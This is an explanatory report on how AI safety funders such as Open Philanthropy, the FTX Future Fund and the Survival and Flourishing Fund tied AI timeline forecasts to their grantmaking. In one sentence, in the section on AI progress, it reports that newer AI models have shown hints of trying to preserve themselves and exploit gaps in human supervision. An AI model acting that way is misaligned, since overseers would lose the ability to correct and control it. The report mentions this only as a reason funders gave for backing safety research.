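Davidson meant his 20% as a starting point that forecasters would then adjust for evidence about AI itself. The gap between it and the 80% that his colleague Cotra's model gave for the same year therefore doesn't necessarily show a sharp disagreement. A funder who averaged the two figures would be treating a deliberately incomplete estimate as a complete one. Neither Karnofsky nor Davidson included a proposal for dividing Open Philanthropy's grants.

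### Cotra's revision

In August 2022 Cotra published new personal forecasts: 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Over two years, her median had moved ten years earlier and her odds of arrival by 2036 had roughly tripled.

The most important reason was a lower bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would speed up the development of more capable ones. If people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one year. A model that only has to automate AI research can also be smaller than one that has to automate every field.

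Lowering the bar also changed her view of training. She had thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills efficiently, which would mean long waits for feedback and a great deal of computation. A model that wrote code for AI research might not need that ability, so she gave more weight to the possibility that scaling up language models to about the size of a brain would be enough, which would take less computation.

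Several smaller points also led her to shorten her timelines. Commercial success could draw more investment into chips and algorithms than she had projected from simple trends. Deep learning had kept improving with scale for two more years, and scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. She saw reasons to lengthen her timelines too, but judged them much weaker. Companies had been slower to turn language models into useful products than she expected, and new research suggested that a model of a given size needed more training data than she had assumed.

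Cotra warned that her numbers were volatile, and a commenter soon noticed an odd drop in them. They imply a nearly 4% chance of transformative AI arriving in each year from 2036 to 2040, but only 1% a year in the following decade. Cotra replied that if the boom in AI spending didn't produce transformative AI, spending growth would have to slow once developers were paying tens of billions of dollars per model. The commenter agreed, but pointed out that nobody could be sure the slowdown would start right around 2040.

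Cotra wrote that her new view should in theory move money towards AI risk from areas such as pandemic preparedness. In practice, she expected no change in funding, because Open Philanthropy had already wanted to spend more on AI and lacked the capacity to find and assess enough grants. Outsiders had suspected this shortage of grantmakers. She expected the biggest effect to be that she and people like her would be more forceful about urgency when recruiting others.

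Both of Cotra's forecasts now look too late to many people, and critics have charged that the first one misdirected Open Philanthropy's funding. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to a single input. Cotra's estimates of the price of computation and of how much companies would spend were close, so she more or less predicted the boom in building data centres. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. Over ten years, 30% annual improvement cuts the computation required to about a fourteenth, while 200% cuts it to about a 59,000th. Cotra had written in the report that she had spent the least time on this component.

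### The Future Fund's offer to pay for a change of mind

Seven weeks after Cotra's revision, the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its probabilities. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead et al., 2022) gave the fund's position on three propositions and how far an argument would have to move each one to win. Nick Beckstead, formerly of the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote it with colleagues including Will MacAskill.

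| Proposition | Fund's position | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |
| If AGI comes by 2070, loss of control over it leads to extinction or drastically limits humanity's future | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |

The fund's definition of AGI was a world in which, for any job a person can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less. This world would include entire companies with AI managers and staff. Less capable AI would also count if it transformed the world as profoundly, so the definition is close to Open Philanthropy's "transformative AI". The fund described its percentages as betting odds it considered fair, and did not derive them from a detailed published model.

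Beckstead explained the dates, speaking for himself. He started from calculations like Davidson's, which give AGI a modest chance before any detailed evidence is considered, and expected AI hardware and algorithms to keep improving for at least a few decades. Progress in deep learning impressed him enough that he would not rule out AGI in the next five to ten years, but no positive argument for such short timelines had changed his view much. He put the yearly probability of AGI about twice as high at the start of the century as at the end. With his 60% total, that works out to roughly 1% a year in the early 2020s, falling to about 0.5% by 2100.

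The thresholds were high but not unreasonable. Moving from 20% to 45% means multiplying the odds by about 3.3, and Cotra had just changed her own odds for 2036 by a factor of three after two years spent mainly thinking about AI. The fund wanted large changes because they would be easier to recognise and have clearer consequences for its work.

The fund also offered smaller prizes that didn't depend on greatly changing its views. It offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the questions, or for a standard critique of its position. It also guaranteed $50,000 each to the three most informative entries and $15,000 to several others. An independent panel of superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting near-term events, could award extra prizes, which gave entrants some protection if the fund judged challenges to its own beliefs unfairly.

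The announcement tied forecasts to grants more directly than anything Open Philanthropy had published. It listed three ways the fund could be wrong: its concern with AI might be "a misguided sideshow", it might not be concentrating on AI enough, or it might be working on the wrong aspects of the problem. Learning that any of these was true would change how the fund allocated "hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)". But the fund did not say what it would do at any particular threshold. If someone had convinced it that AGI had a 45% chance of arriving by 2043, it might have spent faster, switched to projects with quicker results, or taken money from other causes.

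Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the main prizes covered only part of what should matter to a grantmaker. An argument that the fund was working on the wrong aspects of AI could not win one, although the announcement listed that as a possible mistake. One commenter thought that changing the fund's estimate of the cost of solving AI alignment by a factor of ten would affect the value of AI grants as much as lowering its estimate of the risk from 15% to 1.5%, and would be much easier to do. Beckstead replied that the fund had started with something it could communicate and judge fairly cleanly.

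According to a footnote, the percentages were Beckstead's personal probabilities and did not necessarily represent the views of the rest of the team or its donors. The competition was due to run until 23 December 2022, but FTX filed for bankruptcy before then and the whole team resigned. Beckstead added a note that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

### Open Philanthropy's contest and what came after

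Beckstead's note directed entrants to a contest that Open Philanthropy was planning for 2023. Open Philanthropy (2023) described it as the "spiritual successor" to the Future Fund's competition and hoped that people would finish the essays they had already started. The organisation asked for the probability of AGI by 1 January 2043, and the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI came by 2070. Open Philanthropy used "AGI" to mean AI that developers could quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less.

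The contest drew 135 submissions and awarded $225,000 in total, less than half of one of the Future Fund's $500,000 awards. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported that one of the two first prizes of $50,000 went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow for a paper on timelines. They argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years, whether it went well or badly. People who expect to be much richer soon, or dead, have less reason to save, so such an expectation should have made real interest rates high, but rates weren't high. MacAskill later used the same observation to argue for saving. The other first prize went to Quintin Pope for an essay on AI risk.

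A larger award of $75,000 went to the Forecasting Research Institute for its write-up of a 2022 tournament on existential risks, which Schukraft called the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI. Berger and Oehlsen later described the award as the contest's "top prize", but Schukraft had said it was separate from the contest. Open Philanthropy had not paid for the tournament, though in December 2022 it had recommended $6.3 million for the institute's future research.

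Schukraft wrote in a reply to a reader that the winning essays had not moved the judges' views "a ton", and that other staff might have picked different winners. The judges had been looking for the best challenges to their beliefs, so they rewarded authors more sceptical than themselves, without necessarily accepting their arguments. Schukraft announced no change to grants as a result.

Cotra wrote in a 2020 draft that its conclusions did not reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view "yet". By October 2024 Open Philanthropy no longer suggested that it would reach an agreed forecast. It introduced a list of its staff's writings on AI, including Cotra's and Davidson's reports, by explaining that they did not represent an institutional view because "no such view exists". Programme staff often disagreed with one another and with the people they funded.

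In their 2025 essay, Berger and Oehlsen cited an outside forecast, the median date for AGI on the forecasting website Metaculus, which was then June 2033. They wrote that the 2016 estimate of a 10% chance by 2036 had felt very bold at the time, and that some of the organisation's early views now seemed accurate or even conservative. The Metaculus median is three years earlier than the date by which Karnofsky had seen at least a 10% chance, though the two forecasts use different definitions.

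### The forecasts side by side

No AI safety funder appears to have published a percentage split of its budget by arrival date, such as 40% for transformative AI before 2030 and 60% for later. Forecasters who connected their numbers to funding wrote about how much AI should get compared with other causes, or about the general kind of work to support. The last column of the table shows which forecasts were linked to funding in either of these ways.

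| Date | Author | AI that the forecast covers | Probabilities | Stated link to allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | Karnofsky | Transformative AI: a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution | At least 10% by 2036 | Yes: a reason to rank AI highly among causes |
| September 2020 | Cotra | Transformative AI: economic growth ten times faster | About 15% by 2036, 50% by 2050 | Yes, in a 2021 interview: AI's priority and the kind of work, with no amounts |
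| 2021 | Davidson | AGI: human level at almost any intellectual task | 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060, 20% by 2100 | No |
| 2021 | Karnofsky | AI that automates the work behind scientific and technological progress | More than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060, about two thirds by 2100 | No |
| August 2022 | Cotra | Transformative AI, with automated AI research now enough to bring it about | 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040, 60% by 2050 | Yes: more for AI in theory, no change in practice |
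| September 2022 | Beckstead and colleagues | AGI: AI that can replace human labour for $25 an hour or less, or an equal transformation | 20% by 2043, 60% by 2100 | Yes: a large change would redirect hundreds of millions of dollars, in ways not specified |

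## What Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving said about policy

Open Philanthropy never adopted an official arrival date for transformative AI, so its grantmakers had to choose grants without relying on one. It has described the kinds of work it supports, its funding bar (the lowest expected value per dollar at which it will make a grant) and how fast its spending should grow. Until 2024 it explained most changes by how much money it and other funders had, and from 2025 it also mentioned shorter timelines.

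### Why it started with research, institutions and talent

In its first years in the field, Open Philanthropy focused on academic research, institutions that could study possible policies, and training people to work on AI risk. Berger and Oehlsen explain that there were few obvious alternatives. They quote Luke Muehlhauser, who directs the organisation's AI governance work and was unsure in 2020 whether some of the most natural policies would help or do harm. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or might favour AI development in countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might improve international relations by making countries richer, or might leave too little time to work out how to manage the technology.

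A funder that can't tell whether a law would help has little reason to pay for a campaign to pass it, but it can still pay for researchers and analysts, who can change direction once someone finds out what works. Open Philanthropy also gave its grantees a lot of freedom, and ended up supporting groups that disagreed about what the dangers were.

Open Philanthropy said it made these slow grants because it didn't know what else would work. It did not cite long timelines, and Cotra had said that it was betting on a plausible case for AI within 10 to 20 years. In an interview with Smith, Berger recalled that the original argument for working on AI was about the size of the stakes: "It's a low probability, but a really big outcome". That argument can justify a large AI budget, but it doesn't determine how much of the budget should go to work that would produce results quickly.

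### The last dollar and the funding bar

Around 2020 and 2021, Open Philanthropy compared current grants with later ones using the value of its "last dollar". Suppose a funder ranked every grant it will ever have the chance to make by how much good each dollar does, then funded them from the top until the money ran out. The last dollar would go to the lowest-ranked grant it could afford. The funder should make a grant now if it would do more good per dollar than that one, and should turn it down and save the money if it would do less. Making the grants that pass this test still leaves enough money for better ones that come later.

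This example uses invented numbers to show what raises or lowers the funding bar. Suppose a funder has $100 million and will eventually see $40 million of grants that do 10 units of good per dollar, $40 million that do 6, $40 million that do 3, and $100 million that do 1.

| Situation | Where the money runs out | Bar |
|---|---|---|
| The funder has $100 million and is alone in the field | Halfway through the grants worth 3 | 3 |
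| Falling share prices leave it with $50 million | Among the grants worth 6 | 6 |
| It has $100 million, but another funder pays for every grant worth 10 | Among the grants worth 1 | 1 |
| It has $100 million, but AI arrives early and only half of each group comes up in time | Among the grants worth 1 | 1 |

If AI arrives early, the funder has fewer chances to find good grants, so it can be less choosy about those available now. This reasoning assumes that money left over when AI arrives is worthless, which MacAskill would dispute. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a calculation of how far a shorter timeline would lower its bar for AI safety grants.

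Open Philanthropy might not spend its last dollar for decades. After the stock market fell in 2022, it repeated that its main donors planned to give away virtually all of their wealth within their lifetimes. A grantmaker who expects transformative AI in five years can't wait that long to make the final AI safety grant, and would need to base the funding bar on a last dollar spent much earlier.

Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, wrote that each dollar Open Philanthropy spends on global health should do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. That is roughly equivalent to an extra year of healthy life for every $50. Berger gave no such figure for grants to reduce catastrophic risks, so outsiders can't tell exactly how selective the AI grantmakers are.

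Funding also depends on people proposing projects that meet the bar. After the 2024 US election, a member of Open Philanthropy's AI policy staff disputed claims in an online discussion that it avoided funding groups on the political right. The staff member said that Good Ventures had declined to fund some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, but that other donors were willing to fund it and millions of dollars were available. The staff member added that years of searching had found only a few projects that seemed to clear the bar. A critic replied that the funders were partly to blame, because people are reluctant to start organisations that the largest donor may not support.

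The same staff member said that grantmakers who work on AI often disagree about which grants clear the bar, and that they have never decided by majority vote. A few months later, in March 2025, Open Philanthropy warned readers not to think of it as a single, top-down funder. More of its money was coming from donors with their own preferences, and the split between causes reflected its leaders' recommendations less than it once had. The organisation may therefore turn down a project for reasons unrelated to timelines, such as a donor's preference or one grantmaker's judgement.

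### A pause, a higher bar and a plan to double

Open Philanthropy had planned to give about twice as much in 2022 as in 2021, and three times as much by 2025. It changed its plans partway through 2022 because the stock market fell, although its grants still rose from roughly $400 million to more than $650 million. Its available assets fell by about half that year, largely because Moskovitz still owned a lot of Meta stock. It responded in part by roughly doubling its bar for global health grants.

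FTX collapsed in late 2022, ending the Future Fund's funding for AI safety and pandemic prevention. Open Philanthropy then paused new commitments from its catastrophic risks portfolio, which covers the same two subjects. It lifted the pause in early 2023 but raised the bar for these grants. Berger wrote that the organisation wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some grants from the FTX period.

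He gave the example of Wytham Abbey, an event space in Oxford that Open Philanthropy had helped to buy so that people working on catastrophic risks could hold workshops and conferences there. FTX was promising huge sums at the time, so the bar for grants was lower. After FTX collapsed, the purchase would no longer have met the bar, and Open Philanthropy asked the charity that owned the abbey to sell it. Berger regretted the damage that the purchase did to other people's reputations, but didn't think it was a mistake just because it fell below the new bar. He argued that if a funder's expected money halves and none of its past grants look worse, it had been spending too cautiously.

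At the end of 2022, staff began working out how to advise Tuna and Moskovitz on dividing their money between global health and catastrophic risks. They considered the fall in assets, the loss of the Future Fund and the sudden prominence of AI.

The fall in assets was a reason to cut global health funding more than AI safety funding. Staff thought that most global health grants were close to the bar for good done per dollar, so raising it slightly would rule out many of them. Grants to reduce catastrophic risks varied much more, and a slight change would not affect the many that were far above or below the bar.

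The loss of the Future Fund made each remaining dollar for catastrophic risks more valuable. Where it lacks clear data, Open Philanthropy assumes that returns are logarithmic, so that every doubling of a field's funding adds the same amount of good. If F is the total funding and k is a constant, then:

good done = k · ln(F), so the good done by one more dollar = k / F

Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to give away tens of billions of dollars, a prediction that Berger called "very wrongly" optimistic in hindsight. When it stopped expecting that money, its estimate of future funding fell by more than half. Halving future funding doubles the value of an extra dollar, so its estimate of what an extra dollar could achieve more than doubled.

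AI's new prominence was harder to assess. The public was paying much more attention to the risks, but other philanthropists were still giving little to address them. Governments were passing laws and setting up AI safety institutes, which made policy work more promising. Berger had come to expect AI to change the world more than he had previously thought, so he considered avoiding bad outcomes more important. Some of his colleagues had already expected advances on this scale.

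Staff decided to keep the higher bar and aim to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if they could find enough grants that cleared it. Berger estimated that the set of projects above the bar had been growing by about 50% a year, though perhaps more slowly recently. At 50% a year it would double in about 21 months, and at 20% in almost four years. He had not decided whether to lower the bar or move the money elsewhere if growth stopped.

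The pause and the higher bar were therefore responses to a loss of money, along with some embarrassment about how people had been spending it. Two of the three considerations behind the planned doubling also concerned money, and the third was partly about Berger's rising estimate of how much AI would change the world. In March 2024 he expected AI to have "a vast societal impact over the next few decades", a period that covers both short and long timelines, but he didn't say that transformative AI was likely to arrive sooner.

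He also admitted that Open Philanthropy had hired too slowly. Its yearly grants to reduce catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of staff making them only doubled. In 2023 it expanded mainly by recruiting, and its grants in the area hardly rose.

### How AI progress entered the explanation

By March 2025, Open Philanthropy was saying that it had spent too slowly on technical AI safety research in 2024, when it committed about $50 million. It had struggled to hire senior people, and its earlier technical grants had been disappointing. It also admitted that it had been slow to see that progress in AI was making this research more useful.

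Researchers had long predicted that advanced AI might try to preserve itself or exploit gaps in human supervision, but earlier systems weren't capable enough to provide much evidence. Once newer models began to show hints of this behaviour, researchers could study it and test remedies, which was a reason to spend more on technical research even if nobody's timelines had changed. The same review discussed shorter timelines separately, as relevant to the open question of whether Good Ventures should spend significantly faster overall.

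Later in 2025, Berger and Oehlsen divided the organisation's AI work into visibility, safeguards and capacity. Visibility includes testing what new models can do and tracking AI progress. Safeguards are technical methods and policies for preventing the worst outcomes, and capacity means people and institutions. They did not state what share of the budget each category receives. Each includes some work that can produce results soon and some that takes longer. Under capacity, for example, they listed both graduate study and career advice for people who want to move into the field quickly.

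They also gave a new reason for funding talent and institutions. The original reason was that nobody knew which policies would help. The new one was that the field had too few people for the pace of AI development. They pointed out that climate science has tens of thousands of researchers and nuclear safety can draw on decades of institutional knowledge, while AI safety has neither and has to meet its problems "on a deadline". They didn't give a date for the deadline. They judged some of the organisation's early forecasts "accurate or even conservative", but didn't offer a new forecast.

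With so much still uncertain, they chose an "iterative approach", trying several theories of how to make AI go well and adjusting as results come in. This is sensible, but it takes time. A funder that has to wait two years to judge a grant can adjust its strategy four or five times in a decade, but only once in three years. If transformative AI comes soon, Coefficient Giving will have to rely mostly on projects that it can judge in months or already has good reason to trust.

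### The Short Timelines Special Projects team

One of the organisation's goals in early 2025 was to prepare to act faster if transformative AI turned out to be close. That year Claire Zabel, who had previously run the capacity-building programme, launched a team for this purpose called Short Timelines Special Projects. In March 2026 Coefficient Giving said she was still building the team and sorting through projects that might be useful.

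According to Coefficient Giving's page on Claire Zabel, the team researches, identifies and carries out new initiatives that Zabel thinks would be especially helpful if transformative AI comes soon. In a 2026 job advert, Coefficient Giving added that the projects should also be ones that other teams are not already covering or investing in sufficiently. In an earlier advert for the team's chief of staff, it asked for someone agile and well informed about "AI futurism".

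Zabel's colleagues include Max Daniel, a senior programme officer, and Moritz von Knebel, who joined as chief of staff in May 2026, more than a year after the organisation set its goal.

Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published a budget for Zabel's team or a call for proposals from it. In 2026 it launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found ambitious new AI safety organisations, but Ryan Fugate led that work and Coefficient Giving describes it separately from Zabel's team. The call compares AI with aviation, medicine and finance, which have regulators, accident investigators and auditors to protect the public.

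Coefficient Giving has a separate team, which suggests it thought its other programmes were leaving out some work that would matter if AI came soon. Those programmes specialise by subject, such as technical research or policy, and the organisation says that they "hedge across different possible timelines". They cover short timelines as well as long ones, since the technical safety team also funds quick work such as model testing.

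Zabel's team looks for what Coefficient Giving's other teams have missed, so its budget would be a poor measure of the organisation's spending on short timelines, even if outsiders could see it. A small budget might mean that the organisation was giving short timelines little attention, or that the other teams were already doing most of the necessary work.

### Faster spending in 2026

In the March 2026 letter that described a "diversified approach" to AI, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. Its grantmakers had limited time, which they could use to increase funding for existing grantees or to help start organisations that would take much more effort per dollar at first but could absorb large sums in 2027 and 2028. Berger wanted bigger grants immediately, but said he would put "longer-term growth" first if the two conflicted. By "longer-term"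 he meant a year or two ahead, much sooner than the benefits of a doctorate would appear.

Berger also thought the organisation needed to spend less of its attention on the marginal dollar. Many of its best grants had gone to organisations that staff first had to help create, often by finding a founder. Once these organisations existed, the grants were far above the bar. Grantmakers can use a bar to decide which applications to refuse, but not to find founders. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* similarly reports that funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they would like to support, including AI policy in many neglected countries and software to protect AI companies from theft.

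The March letter also described a gap between research on the future of AI and decisions about grants. Berger wrote that even a very good paper on using AI labour for safety research leaves a funder far from knowing what to fund. Cotra, Davidson and Joe Carlsmith, whose work had shaped the organisation's forecasts, had all left in 2025. Berger was glad that outside groups such as Forethought could now do that kind of research, but he wanted more staff who could turn it into funding plans.

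About six months later, spending was rising much faster than the letter had suggested. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Oehlsen wrote that Coefficient Giving was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and field-building in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Oehlsen had led the organisation's AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking for 18 months.

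Oehlsen's first reason for urgency was that many experts had come to think transformative AI might arrive sooner, perhaps within a few years, and her own timelines had shortened too. She mentioned rapid progress in AI capabilities, the growing use of AI agents to write software, the revenue of the leading companies and her own daily use of AI. She gave no probabilities or dates. She thought most of the organisation's work would be worth doing even if timelines were long.

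She also expected a wave of donations from new philanthropists. Like Carol N, she argued that organisations need time to prepare for that much money, so a dollar they receive today is worth more than one they receive in two years.

Coefficient Giving also changed its approval process, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigates it. Staff approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking with him. He is setting up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Staff also began making much larger grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Staff time was still the main limit on the organisation's impact, as it had been in 2024, when Berger complained about slow hiring.

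For comparison, Coefficient Giving sped up its global health spending without citing AI timelines as the reason. Its 2024 review described cutting support for GiveWell's recommended charities to $100 million a year. Coefficient Giving later raised the total for 2026 to 2028 to $4.5 billion, according to *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid 2026). Otis Reid, who leads the organisation's global health work, said he expected philanthropic funding to grow a great deal, and that spending more now would pay for good projects and create larger ones for future donors to support.

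In its *Request for Proposals* (2026), a call for new global health funds, Coefficient Giving says it is increasing its giving "primarily to prepare for" billions of dollars in new philanthropic money. The expected donations were enough to speed up its spending on malaria, so its AI spending might also have risen in 2026 even if nobody's timelines had changed. It has not said how large that rise would have been.

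## What the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund said

The Long-Term Future Fund and Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund left more of the timelines question to individuals than Coefficient Giving did. The Survival and Flourishing Fund collects separate judgements from a changing panel whose members don't have to agree. The Long-Term Future Fund relied on a handful of managers, who gave their own opinions when the public asked. Neither fund appears to have published its own forecast.

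### How the S-process turns opinions into grants

An application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund goes first to the Speculators, trusted people chosen by Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers. They decide whether it receives a Speculation Grant. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) made this step compulsory for the first time. According to the fund, over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. A Recommender can add an application that has not received one.

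Next, under the 2024 rules, the Recommenders must at least skim every application that has a Speculation Grant, but they choose which to study closely. They can also invite organisations to apply. They discuss the applications in meetings and can change their evaluations until the last meeting ends.

An algorithm then combines their judgements. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, each evaluator ranks the projects by priority, and each funder decides how much to defer to each evaluator.

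The evaluators don't need to agree on a timeline. Suppose a funder has $900,000 and defers equally to three evaluators, so that each in effect directs $300,000. One expects transformative AI within three years and gives top priority to a $300,000 project to draft emergency rules. The other two expect it after twenty years, rank that project last and prefer doctoral fellowships. The first evaluator's share still pays for the emergency project. If the funder had averaged the three rankings, the project would probably have received nothing. The real calculation is more complicated because several evaluators often want the same project, but one strong supporter can be enough to secure a grant.

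The result somewhat resembles Dickens's method of splitting money between plans for different arrival dates. But Dickens weighted each plan by its probability, and nobody claims that the Recommenders are a representative sample of beliefs about AI. The fund invites them from a list of candidates it draws up with the funders.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has divided its evaluators, called Recommenders, into groups based on values. In 2024 it added a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track, each with three Recommenders and its own budget, alongside a main track with six. It argued that each value tends to be championed by one political side, so a panel looking for consensus may neglect both. Someone could make a similar argument for a track devoted to short timelines, but the fund had no such track in its 2024 or 2026 rounds.

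In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund added rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. In announcing the self-enhancement round, the fund asked what the next century of such technology could look like, and also presented enhancement as a way for people to keep pace with AI. It didn't say that it expects AI to take a century to develop.

Speculation Grants now seem to be paid faster. In 2024 the fund told applicants to expect payment between three weeks and three months after approval, and by 2026 most organisations received it within a month. The fund gave no reason for the change.

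### Tallinn's priorities and his pledge

Tallinn's published priorities in the early 2020s focused on existential risks from advanced technologies such as AI. He said he chose them because other charitable causes depend on humanity surviving, because a fairly small number of institutions develop the dangerous technologies and so could be influenced, and because the problem still received disproportionately little money. All three reasons would hold whether transformative AI was five or fifty years away.

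He sounded more urgent in 2024. Replying to a reader of his giving report for 2023, he wrote that the top priority should be to slow the AI race down quickly, which would leave time for more deliberate projects. He added that he found it surprisingly rare for a project to inspire confidence that it would do more good than harm. He did not say how soon he expected the race to end.

Tallinn had also committed himself to a minimum level of giving, which he announced in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*. For each year from 2020 to 2024 he promised grants worth 20,000 ether, a cryptocurrency, at its lowest price that year:

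minimum giving in a year = 20,000 × lowest price of ether in that year

The lowest price in 2023 was $1,190.03, which committed him to giving $23.8 million, and he gave $44 million. In 2024 the lowest price was $2,100, which raised the commitment to $42 million, and he gave $51 million.

Tallinn's pledge formula doesn't include a date for the arrival of advanced AI. It multiplies a constant number of coins by ether's lowest price, so the commitment rose by 76% between 2023 and 2024 only because ether became more expensive. Using the lowest price protected Tallinn from having to give more than he could afford after a crash, and the constant number of coins favoured neither the early years nor the late ones. His actual giving is also inconclusive, since it rose by $7 million, which might suggest growing urgency, but the amount he gave beyond his pledge fell from about $20 million to $9 million.

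The pledge ran through the end of 2024. In April 2025, a reader asked Tallinn whether he had an end-game plan for his giving in light of his timelines. He replied, "no plan, my timelines are quite uncertain" (Tallinn, 2025), and added that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it would not be at all obvious what to spend it on.

The second part of the answer matters more for allocation. Under Dickens's rule, a donor who was sure that money would stop mattering in two years should give half of it each year. The rule sets the yearly total but not what to fund, and some obvious options, such as doctorates, would be useless. Tallinn had named slowing the race as his priority the year before, but naming a priority does not identify organisations that could achieve it with a large sum in two years.

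In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, Tallinn called the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money "ridiculously contested" and explained that the fund had begun offering matching pledges partly to help applicants raise money elsewhere. Under such a pledge, a funder matches outside donations up to a limit, for instance by giving $2 for every $1. A fund can have far more worthwhile applications than it can pay for and still not know which would help most if AI were two years away. Tallinn had no plan for the end but kept giving, and had already made over $4 million of grants in the first quarter of 2025 and promised at least $10 million to that year's round.

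### What the Long-Term Future Fund's managers believed

The Long-Term Future Fund gave a single strong supporter of a grant less power than the S-process does. In 2020 its managers scored applications from −5 to +5 and funded those that averaged at least 2.5. With five managers, an application that one manager scored 5 still needed an average of nearly 2 from the other four. By 2023 the fund received so many applications that it assigned most of them to one manager each, with the chair checking the result, which gave each manager's own beliefs more influence.

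Some of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from Tallinn through the S-process. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported in *July 2021* that the fund had received $675,000 from him through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tallinn had deferred to Recommenders, who had deferred to the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, so his own view of AI timelines had little influence on where that money went.

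The managers also had little reason to plan their spending over many years. Adam Gleave, an AI researcher and one of the five managers, said in the December 2020 question session *Long-Term Future Fund* that major donors often have an endowment and must decide how much of it to give now. The fund, by contrast, continually received new donations and expected them to grow. Gleave thought it had a strong case for spending everything it received except a small reserve to even out fluctuations. According to another answer in the session, the fund generally paid for everything above a certain bar, without explicitly considering how much money it had. Its spending therefore rose mainly when it received better applications. In May 2021, EA Funds expected the fund to spend between $3 million and $8 million that year, up from $1.4 million in 2020.

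The December 2020 session contains a few remarks about when AI would arrive. One manager put about a 40% chance on the first transformative AI coming from a company that did not yet exist or was still at the earliest stage of raising money. The manager thought the chance would be perhaps 20% if the AI came within 20 years, and attributed part of the difference to "not expecting transformative AI particularly soon". The two figures imply only that the manager's probability of arrival within 20 years was at most 75%. At 75%, a new company would have to be certain to build the AI if it came later.

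A different manager said that if they were certain that very advanced AI was coming soon and would look like large neural networks, they would be unlikely to fund speculative work on other routes to AGI. They weren't certain of this, and were willing to fund any kind of AI safety work that enough smart researchers found promising. They also expected that most research into such uncertainties wouldn't produce strong enough evidence to change any grants.

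Other answers assumed that there would be time to spend money. When asked what the managers would do with $1 billion, one said it would take at least a decade to distribute. The same manager would keep a substantial part in reserve for quick, expensive actions, such as buying the AI company DeepMind at the last minute to prevent a disaster. Such a reserve would prepare for short timelines without relying on them. The managers also mostly agreed that this century was unusually influential, though the fund had paid for two projects on patient philanthropy.

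### The 2023 argument about what timelines should change

In September 2023, six months after the release of GPT-4, the managers answered another set of questions in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, which Zhang (2023) hosted. Greg Colbourn, a reader who wanted a worldwide halt to AGI development, asked them by what year they saw a 10% chance of AGI.

At the Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 session, only one manager, Daniel Eth, gave dates in reply. His median estimate for AGI was about 15 years away, or roughly 2038, with high uncertainty. His 10% mark, the date by which he gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving, was less than ten years away. Colbourn asked him to keep that in mind when making grants. Eth answered that specific changes in these numbers were "unlikely to be cruxy", meaning they probably wouldn't change the fund's decisions. He said that being certain AGI would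 come in a particular year of that decade would affect some decisions, but that moving the 10% mark by a few years would matter less.

Colbourn thought it would matter enormously if the 10% mark fell in 2023 or 2024, because alignment research would not have time to succeed. In that case, Colbourn argued, funders should move most of their resources into buying time by campaigning for a moratorium. Linchuan Zhang asked for examples of grants the fund had wrongly made or refused. Colbourn listed organisations that the fund should be supporting, most of them founded since GPT-4, but didn't know which had applied.

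The managers disagreed about buying time. Lawrence Chan, who had recently joined, strongly agreed that this kind of policy work was important and had funded some through Lightspeed Grants, another programme that used the S-process. Chan said the Long-Term Future Fund did little to seek out projects, so its grants depended on who applied. Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, wasn't sure whether such campaigns would help or do harm. Parikh worried that if developers stopped training larger models while chips kept improving and piling up, AI could leap ahead suddenly once the pause ended, a problem known as an "overhang". Parikh thought plans that avoided this problem were mostly unachievable.

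Chan and Parikh could have agreed on timelines and still voted differently on an application from a group campaigning for a pause. Colbourn's argument depends on short timelines and on a moratorium being achievable and helpful. A manager who doubted either of the last two would have no reason to move money to pause campaigns, however soon they expected AGI.

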